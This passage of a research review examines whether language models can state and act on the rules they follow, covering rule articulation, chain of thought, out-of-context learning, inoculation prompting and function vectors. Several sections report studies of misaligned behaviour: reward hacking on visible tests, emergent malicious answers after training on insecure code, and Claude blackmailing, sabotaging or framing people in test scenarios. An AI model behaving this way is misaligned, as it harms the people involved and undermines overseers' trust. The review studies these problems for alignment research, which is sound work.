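The objection is also weaker for functions than for labels. A model that sorts shapes into "yes" and "no" can always reuse a label it has seen. But suppose the examples come from 20x − 13, with inputs no higher than 20 and therefore outputs no higher than 387. The right output for 100 is 1987. No weighted average of the examples' outputs is that large, so to produce it the model has to use how the output changes with the input.

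## Whether a model can state the rule it acts on

A model may learn the function f(x) = 20x − 13 well enough to answer 1987 for an input of 100 but still be unable to write down the formula. Another model may write the formula correctly and then miscalculate f(100). An experimenter can look for both mismatches by asking for an articulation, the model's own statement of the rule that its answers follow.

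GPT-3.5-turbo's success at naming a function had almost no correlation with its success at using it, so neither ability can be used to measure the other. One concern in the dispute over verbal report in people is that someone may fail to state a rule only because the question was a poor test of what they know. In the experiments below, the model either saw examples of the rule in its prompt or knew the concept from pretraining. Models that describe habits acquired in later training raise separate problems.

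### Labelling by a rule and stating it

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave OpenAI models short lists of words labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the list contained the word "lizard". The models had to label a new list, choose the rule from two descriptions, or state it in their own words.

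Each prompt contained 64 labelled lists. Half had alterations that helped to identify the rule precisely. For example, if the rule is that a list contains "dog", only a list with "DOG" shows whether capitals matter. In the harder version of the labelling task, the new list was altered in a way that none of the examples were.

A model's statement of a rule is only interesting if the model follows that rule, so the researchers scored each model on the three kinds of rule, out of 29, for which its labels were most accurate.

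| Model | Labelling ordinary lists | Labelling altered lists | Choosing the rule from two | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled nine out of ten altered lists correctly, but it did no better than guessing at recognising the rule. GPT-4 always recognised the rule but often failed to state it. However, a model could pass the recognition test by choosing the description that most resembled the lists. The scores for stating the rule might have been lower on a full set of rules, because each model was asked to state only the three rules whose lists it labelled best.

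GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so it may have been bad at giving explanations. Sherburn and colleagues therefore trained it further, first on labelled lists. It then labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered lists correctly for ten kinds of rule, but stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. Next, they trained it on correct explanations of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten. Lack of practice in explaining is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for these failures, although ten kinds of rule gave it little variety to learn from.

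Even perfect labelling would leave some doubt about which rule a model was using. The researchers point out that a model that seems to look for "lizard" might also accept the made-up word "zyrpluk", so they gave credit for an unexpected rule if it described the model's answers over a wide range of lists. Most of this work dates from the first half of 2023, and the reasoning models that Beger and colleagues tested later were much better at stating the rules they followed.

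### Right answers after wrong rules

Models can do worse at applying a rule learned from examples when they use chain of thought, even though it gives them a chance to work out the rule and then use it. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets in which examples followed a hidden rule, including number lists, symbol grids and sentences to translate into an artificial language. The models got about 30% of the answers right when answering directly and about 25% with chain of thought, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Direct answering had the higher average on every dataset.

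To find out why, the researchers used separate prompts to test whether six of the models could state the rule after seeing examples, and whether they could apply the true rule to a new case when given it. One of the two datasets was MiniSCAN, in which some made-up words have a fixed translation and others repeat or reorder the words around them. The models were better at applying the true rule than at finding it.

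On MiniSCAN, the models passed the separate tests of both stages in only 5.32% of cases, but with chain of thought they answered 16.65% correctly. So in at least two thirds of the cases they answered correctly, they had failed at least one of the tests. Zheng and colleagues infer that a second, implicit process often supplies the right answer when the written reasoning is wrong.

In one of their cases, the hidden rule was to keep every number after the first zero, and the new list was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B wrote a program that looked for numbers smaller than the one before. Running that program gives [89, 21, 53, 40]. In the same response, the model's own answer was [53, 40, 93], which is correct and cannot have come from the rule it had written.

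The researchers then tried to estimate how often this happens. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly with chain of thought. They counted implicit reasoning as successful if the model had also answered correctly without it, and explicit reasoning as successful if the model had stated the right rule. Questions where only implicit reasoning succeeded outnumbered those where only explicit reasoning succeeded by 7.5 to 1 on number lists and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

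These ratios are weak evidence of an implicit process. A correct direct answer shows that the model can answer without writing out any reasoning, but not that it did so when it wrote some. Let D be the share of these questions that the model also answers correctly without reasoning, and E the share for which it states the right rule. Then

(only implicit succeeds) − (only explicit succeeds) = D − E.

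The ratio is therefore above one whenever the model passes the first test more often than the second. Suppose D is 75%, E is 40%, and success on one test is independent of success on the other. Implicit reasoning then succeeds where explicit reasoning fails on 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of the questions, and the reverse happens on 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%, so the ratio is 4.5. This calculation does not depend on how the model reached its answers when it wrote out its reasoning.

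The test for stating the rule was also stricter than the test for answering. For number lists, a stated program had to give the right output for every available list. A program could be wrong about one of those lists and still give the right output for the list in the question, so some successes credited to implicit reasoning may have come from a partly correct written rule. The three categories also leave out questions where the model failed both tests. The researchers describe the figures as "intuitive yet practical estimates".

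A better measure would use more cases like Llama's. When a model writes its rule as a program, a researcher can run the program on the list in each question and count how often the output differs from the model's answer. Each difference is a case where the model did not carry out the rule it wrote.

### Whether reasoning models reverse the result

Zheng and colleagues also tested three early reasoning models on three of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, OpenAI's o1-mini 18.7% and Alibaba's QwQ-32B 13.5%. Four ordinary models averaged between 22.5% and 28.4% when answering directly. The researchers conclude that even long reasoning doesn't overcome the problem.

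Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, suggests a more favourable conclusion. On these three datasets, V3 averaged 26.5% with direct answers but only 12.8% with chain of thought. R1 averaged 26.8%, about twice V3's score with chain of thought. Training a model to reason had therefore removed the disadvantage of chain of thought on average, though R1 did better than V3's direct answers on symbol grids and worse on translation.

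Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Beger and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 solved more grid puzzles when it reasoned for longer. The advantage of direct answering probably doesn't hold for the leading models of late 2026. A fair test would run the same current models on these datasets with reasoning on and off, and check the token counts.

### Good rules badly applied

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the difficulty seems to lie in applying the rule. The researchers asked GPT-4 to propose rules that fitted a set of examples, and it could propose five at a time. A program checked the rules against the examples, and GPT-4 could revise the best one after seeing where it failed, for up to three rounds in total. Then either a program or GPT-4 itself applied the final rule to new cases.

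The table shows the percentage of new cases with correct answers. In the first column of results, GPT-4 answered from the examples without proposing a rule.

| Task | GPT-4, from examples | GPT-4's rule, applied by a program | GPT-4's rule, applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects turn on a light | 64.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 93.3 | 67.6 |
| Number lists | 65.1 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
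| Small coloured grids | 33.1 | 18.7 | 10.8 |

GPT-4 applied its own rules less accurately than the program did in every task, and the gap was by far the largest on MiniSCAN. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the share of MiniSCAN tasks with every new case correct fell from 85% with the program to almost zero with GPT-4. But if GPT-4 had an independent 67.6% chance of getting each new case right, it would get all ten cases in a task right only 2% of the time, so most of the drop comes from counting only tasks with all ten correct.

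They conclude that GPT-4 fails to understand the rules it proposes, but their own method suggests that it did understand the rules for number lists and grids. GPT-4 wrote those rules in ordinary English, then translated them into programs a computer could run. It could not have translated them accurately without interpreting them correctly, so when it misapplied them, it probably understood the rules but made mistakes in carrying them out. The MiniSCAN rules were in a formal notation that gave each rule a priority, and applying them meant working through several nested steps in the right order. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step didn't help, however, and neither did taking a majority vote among several of its answers.

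GPT-4 showed the opposite mismatch on the coloured grids. It got 33.1% of them right from the examples, but the rules it wrote gave the right grid only 18.7% of the time, even when a program carried them out without error. This advantage did not extend to whole puzzles. The share of puzzles with every new grid right was about the same with either method, at 13.8% from the examples and 14.6% with the rule.

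Differences in method explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Zheng and colleagues' finding that stating a rule is harder than applying one. On MiniSCAN, the program got every new case right in 85% of tasks when GPT-4 had several proposals and feedback, but in 46% when GPT-4 had to propose one rule set without revising it. The models in Zheng and colleagues' study also had one attempt and no checker. A model's skill at stating rules therefore depends heavily on whether something else tests its proposals.

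### Correct definitions and failed uses

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts that the models already knew from pretraining. The concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

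Potemkin understanding is named after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In its formal definition, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to whatever the interpretation counts as valid and 0 to everything else, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on S but differs from it elsewhere.

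Using a short test to check understanding relies on the idea that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test can expose the mistake. A model might misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and then a short test would not be enough.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept could also apply it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed on about 28% of questions about whether something was an instance of it, 40% of requests to write an instance, and 40% of requests to edit one. The paper reports the 28% error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that random guessing scores 1.

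A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse and harder to read. However, it then halves all three rates, though only the first had been doubled. Its stronger objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers did not give people the same tasks for comparison. Ellis's experiment supports this, since his Rule group had mastered the Welsh rules but still often failed to apply them. Without human scores, it is unclear how unusual the models' failures are.

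The researchers reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes shown in the paper, but they support this with selected examples. They also anticipated the objection that one definition is too small a test. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify some instances correctly as well. Meeting this requirement only modestly raised the model's chance of answering ten more classification questions without a mistake, which is a demanding standard.

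They also measured consistency by having a model write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether it was an instance. On average, the judgment contradicted what the model had set out to write about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. According to the forum post, this is the more promising measure. It doesn't depend on a definition or on a comparison with people, though a contradiction could come from a mistake in either the writing or the judging.

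In another automatic test, the models wrote further questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The test counted about 31% of their grades as wrong, which the researchers call a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. It is not strictly a lower bound, because the models were asked to make some answers slightly wrong. If a model accidentally wrote a correct answer instead and then rightly accepted it, the test would count this as a misunderstanding of the concept.

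*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can explain rules they fail to apply because explaining and applying use separate, uncoordinated pathways. It calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". A difference in test scores can't establish this, because a single system could easily define a rhyme scheme and still fail to follow it. Textbooks contain thousands of definitions of the ABAB scheme, so a model can reproduce one from memory, but to complete a poem it has to satisfy the rhyme, the sense and the grammar at once.

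An experimenter could narrow down why a model misuses a concept it can define by including the model's own correct definition in the prompt when it has to use the concept. If the mistakes disappear, the model knew the definition but had not used it. If they remain, the model has trouble applying the definition.

### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

Suppose a model sees the pairs (9, 167) and (4, 67), answers 287 for 15, and, when asked how, says that it used 20x − 13. This rule fits both pairs and the answer, but the model may have worked it out from the pairs only when asked. A second model could read the same prompt and state the same rule, but it would not be reporting how the first model reached 287. Sherburn and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a correct statement may just be the most likely continuation of the text.

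A rule that the model writes before its answer could have produced that answer, but Llama's program shows that it need not have.

To test whether a model acts on the rule it states, an experimenter can stop the model once it has written the rule, replace the rule with another, and let the model continue. This is the test for explicit use, applied to a rule the model wrote itself. However, if the new rule contradicts the example pairs in the prompt, the model may keep its original answer because it noticed the contradiction and corrected it.

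Showing only one pair avoids this problem. The pair (4, 67) fits 20x − 13, but it also fits 19x − 9, which gives 276 when x is 15. The experimenter can replace any straight line the model proposes with another through the same point. If the model's answer stays the same, it didn't come from the written rule. If the answer changes to match the new rule, and keeps doing so with other functions, the written rule is controlling it.

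Deleting the rule is less informative, because a model that still answers 287 without it may have two ways of reaching that answer and may use the written rule when it is present.

Zheng and colleagues ran a cruder version of this intervention. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number instead of reasoning before they answered. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer, so putting more text between the examples and the answer seems to lower accuracy somewhat by itself. But on two datasets, models did better after this irrelevant text than after real reasoning. The content of the reasoning must therefore have influenced those answers, even if it only made them worse. Because the experiment replaced the whole chain of thought, it can't show whether the stated rule or some other part of the reasoning was responsible.

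None of these edits can test a rule that the model states after answering, because changing the statement cannot affect an earlier answer, so the experimenter has to look inside the network. Sherburn and colleagues suggest checking whether the same internal activity contributes to both the labels and the stated rule. The most convincing result would be that changing a single internal state for the slope changes both the answer and the stated formula. If only the answer changed, the model's statement would have come from a separate reading of the examples.

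## Stated rules and examples as training data

An experimenter can also give a model a rule through its training data instead of its prompt. They could train one copy of a model on sentences saying that a function called "plim" computes 20x − 13, and another copy on thousands of plim's inputs and outputs. They would then ask both copies for plim(15), with neither the formula nor any examples in the prompt. To answer 287, the first copy would have to apply a formula it was trained only to state. Asking the second copy for the formula would test the opposite step, from computing the function to describing it.

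### From description to behaviour

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Another, Aardvark, answers the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small set of documents that described the chatbots but contained no examples of their replies. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, without mentioning the chatbot's task, and GPT-3 had to reply as that chatbot without writing any reasoning first.

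After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the automatic marking. When they trained it on 300 paraphrases of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. They checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the task.

The training set also included three more chatbots with different tasks, and it contained both descriptions and examples for these. The model could learn from them that a description predicts how a chatbot replies, then apply this to the seven chatbots it knew only from descriptions. The added examples improved the score when the descriptions were paraphrased in many ways, but when the descriptions were repeated copies, the score was still no higher than the untrained model's.

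Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked for them in a new prompt, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them. Ellis's Rule group had a similar problem with Welsh. The comparison between models is not quite fair, though, because the small ones were also worse at these tasks when the description was in the prompt.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best score was 9%. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless it had combined the two facts.

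A description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of up to 1 for a positive film review and 10 for replying in German. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. A model already trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A model not trained on them never found the larger reward.

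GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to identify the task. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) used short Python programs made of random arithmetic steps, which no model could have already learned. They first trained Qwen3-14B on the code of 100 programs, together with 30 worked examples of each. Then they trained it on the code of 100 other programs without examples. It gave the right output for 37% of the inputs to this second set. Either stage alone achieved little, so the model seems to have needed practice in connecting code with behaviour before it could make much use of new code.

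After the first stage, training on the code of a new program worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. The comparison is fair because both methods started from the same first stage, but that stage used 3,000 examples of other programs. The models were more reliable when they had the code in their prompt.

Cook and colleagues also tried new ciphers on GPT-4o. Training on examples that favoured certain alphabet shifts made it worse at the other shifts, the same familiarity problem GPT-4 had in 2023. Training on the cipher's code mostly avoided this. Training on both gave the best results, so the examples helped even when the model had learned the rule from a statement.

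### From examples to description

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on 19 functions, such as x + 14 and x divided by 3 and rounded down. Each function had a name made of six random letters. Each basic training document showed what one or more functions returned for particular inputs, but none gave a definition. When the researchers asked what a function computed, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition for most of the simple ones. It did well even with x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in its pretraining data. It was less accurate on functions that combine multiplication with addition or subtraction, such as 20x − 13.

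In another task, the training documents gave only distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones. GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. When choosing a food that people commonly eat there, it gave the right option an average probability of 57%, although the other options came from neighbouring countries.

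The prompt contained no examples, so GPT-3.5 could not work out the rule by rereading them. It might still have recalled memorised pairs and worked out the rule from those while answering. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely because GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 training documents in its prompt. Their argument is strong for the cities, where the model essentially failed with the documents in its prompt, and weaker for the functions, where it had some success.

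The names probably helped. In a version without names, each document showed three pairs from one of two functions, and the model had to identify both functions from a list of options. It did better than chance but still poorly.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues moved from studying functions to studying habits. They trained models to make risky choices, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the answer was "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another of their examples, in which a model trained on code with security flaws could state that it writes insecure code.

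*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the lottery result to require access to the model's own internal workings, but a simpler explanation is possible. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of self-description with a very small change to the weights. They reproduced nearly all of that change's effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. If that pattern makes everything to do with risk more likely, it could produce both the risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" without the model detecting anything about itself.

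This explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also describes. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly chosen numbers for how much each attribute mattered. The model could then report those numbers accurately without seeing any of its choices. A general push towards risk, or towards anything else, would not give the model those numbers.

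According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models not trained to describe themselves do so unreliably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that different models tend to agree with the same statements, so a model can predict much of its own behaviour by describing models in general. A stricter test is to question a model about the ways it differs from other models. On that basis, the paper concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge, though further training might give it to them.

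### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or as training data. One set of documents described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They tested the model in the reverse order, giving the description and asking for the name.

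With all the documents in its prompt, Gemini was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing among the four names given as options. The set also contained other celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the question. So the score partly reflects a bias towards certain names, but the model had clearly not learned to use the facts in reverse.

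Putting the documents in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning on them for logical inferences, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The advantage was smaller when the facts formed a connected system of 110 categories, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after training on them.

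Lampinen and colleagues reduced the gap by having a model rephrase the documents and write out their implications, then adding the results to the training set. Gemini often did better after this training than with the original documents in its prompt. A reader could have inferred everything in the additions from the original documents, much as Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases gave no new facts about Pangolin, but the additions presented each fact in more forms. After training on a statement, a model seems able to use it mainly in forms close to those in the training text, whereas it can reorganise a statement in its prompt.

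Preliminary tests compared giving Gemini examples in its prompt with training it on them. The examples showed an invented procedure, the "derivatoid", which changes mathematical expressions by unusual rules, such as turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep". With few examples, Gemini did better when they were in its prompt. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, but adding more to the training data steadily improved its results.

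This may be why Treutlein and colleagues found that training worked better than prompting. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 relevant examples for each question about a function, but gave it at most 200 in a prompt and did not allow chain of thought. They also chose their tasks to show what training could achieve. The small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained from scratch also generalized more by rule from their weights than from their context, so neither training nor prompting is better for every kind of generalization.

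### Stating a trait so that a model does not absorb it

A stated rule can also reduce what a model learns from examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then replied to unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. They repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then tested the model without it. The model replied in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish but not in capitals.

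Their explanation is that training changes the weights less when the model already expects the text. The usual measure of prediction error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually appeared. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the error from 4.6 to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less toward Spanish in general.

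The content of the instruction matters. Training on insecure code can make a model more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. An instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error largely prevented this, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then helped stop the model from absorbing Spanish, although it doesn't mention language. After similar training about Alice and capital letters, "You are Alice" was less effective at stopping the model from absorbing capitals.

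In *Inoculation Prompting* (a different paper with the same main title), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. Asking for such programs in the training prompts made the trained models write more programs that worked generally, while unrelated instructions helped much less. In four of five comparisons, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it after training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

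The fifth comparison is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. None of the instructions made an untuned Qwen 2 model write such programs, yet they still worked when used in training. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during training.

These results suggest that when a training prompt states a rule that already accounts for the examples, the model learns less from those examples about how to behave without the rule. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that, in their own documents, a model may learn less from a sentence that earlier sentences have made predictable. Experimenters who want to measure implicit learning should therefore leave the rule out of both the training and test prompts.

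The trait does not disappear, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested the method on training data that led models to identify themselves as Hitler. After training with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, the models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so in 90% of answers when the instruction was restored. Without a system prompt, they also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to other questions 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the instruction. With some other prompts, their rate reached 13%.

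The model probably does not always interpret the instruction that brings the trait back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the context in which bad behaviour belonged. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still produced the behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs. A model using the instruction explicitly would have responded to the negation, so the instruction was probably acting at least partly as a trigger.

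### Training on reasons and training on cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of teaching Anthropic's models much broader behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of training. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words.

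| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action and better reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The assistant behaved well in every case that resembled the test, so the difference between 15% and 3% came from how it explained itself. To get the better explanations, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its ethical obligations, then deleted that instruction before training. This is the reverse of inoculation, because the training prompt no longer accounted for the behaviour. They also report that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses lowered the rate further. This follows from Tan and colleagues' explanation,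 because good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction.

The advice transcripts were less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. But training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on cases like the test.

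Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The results support this, but they do not show that the models learned principles. A model trained on reasons may write out reasons in the test before it acts, which may help as a chain of thought does. In one response in the paper, the model considers five options before rejecting blackmail. Requiring the model to act immediately would show how much of the improvement depends on writing out reasons first. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

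The advice transcripts contain reasons, but they are still examples. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents describing the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on the largest such set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories include examples of good behaviour, so this did not test description alone. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so recall and action were more closely linked than in Berglund and colleagues' small models. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had not fully applied the description to themselves.

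OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with documents about AI behaviour. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI led to similar results. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and documents, so it is unclear why their results differ.

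Alignment training may therefore often change behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios. They show that some training carries over to new situations much better than other training, but they don't show that the better training carries over to most new situations.

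## What instructions and examples do inside the model

Two prompts can lead a model to answer "Cairo". One gives the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and then names Egypt. The other pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and then names Egypt. The model's internal state may differ between the two prompts even though its answer is the same. Researchers can look for such differences in models whose weights are public.

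### Making a function vector

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt and updates it at each layer. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's vector.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) used these heads to extract a task from one prompt and insert it into another. Todd, Li and colleagues gave a model many prompts that each contained several examples of one task, such as finding a word's opposite. They recorded each head's output at the last token, just before the answer, and averaged it over the prompts. Averaging removes most of what depends on particular words, leaving what the prompts have in common.

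They then looked for the heads that mattered. They shuffled the answers within each prompt, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's effect was the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

After averaging these effects over many prompts and tasks, they chose the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, they chose 10 of 448. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

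v(t) = ā₁(t) + ā₂(t) + … + ā₁₀(t)

Finally, they added v(t) to the last token's vector in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The new prompt contained a question but no examples or instruction. They also tried prompts with shuffled examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation.

| Model | No examples | With vector added | Shuffled examples | With vector added |
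|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten intact examples. With the vector alone, GPT-J answered a little over half of those questions correctly.

Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers carry out. It also holds more than a list of likely answers. Converting the vector for capital cities into words gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but when the researchers built a new vector for opposites that matched only the original's 100 most likely words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

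Some vectors could be combined by adding and subtracting them. The researchers took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". GPT-J then gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic for opposites worked only 7% of the time.

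### Vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. They had a large Llama model write instructions for 50 simple tasks and used the five that worked best for each. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task.

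The study covered 12 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and examined four of them most closely. The table shows how well those four did without any added vector and how many of the 20 most important heads were the same for examples and instructions.

| Model | Ten examples | Instruction only | Neither | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 75% | 71% | 15% | 7 of 20 |
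| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 83% | 11% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82% | 77% | 13% | 4 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 85% | 85% | 8% | 4 of 20 |

Instructions and examples therefore worked about equally well but depended on mostly different attention heads. The overlap is still very unlikely to be due to chance, because these models have 672 or 1,024 heads, and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

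Vectors made from instructions also worked in prompts that contained only the question. In the best models, they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They did poorly in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because the researchers added them at an unsuitable layer.

In the other three models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger push in the same direction.

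They also report that the heads found with instructions are more useful for examples than the heads found with examples are for instructions. The table gives the average effect of each set of heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points of probability.

| How the researchers found the heads | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
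| With examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| With instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The claim rests partly on the heads found with instructions having a larger effect in prompts with examples (0.37) than the heads found with examples had in prompts with instructions (0.19). But the best heads also had a larger effect in prompts with examples (1.47) than in prompts with instructions (0.67). As a share of the best heads' effect in the same prompts, the heads found with instructions achieved 25% and those found with examples achieved 28%. The second percentage is also higher in the other three models, by a wider margin, so the asymmetry reverses on a relative scale.

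The researchers also built mixed vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and the activity produced by the other. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the activity from examples than the other way around. This is better evidence for the asymmetry, although the activity from examples may simply have been stronger.

Post-training affected the two kinds of vector differently in OLMo 2. Vectors from examples already worked in the base model. Vectors from instructions improved after training on model responses and again after training on preferences, but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. Preference training was also the stage that made a later OLMo model better at keeping to its instruction in Camassa and Shiller's scripted conversations. Learning from examples may come largely from pretraining, and much of the mechanism for following instructions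 may come later.

### Different tasks or different formats

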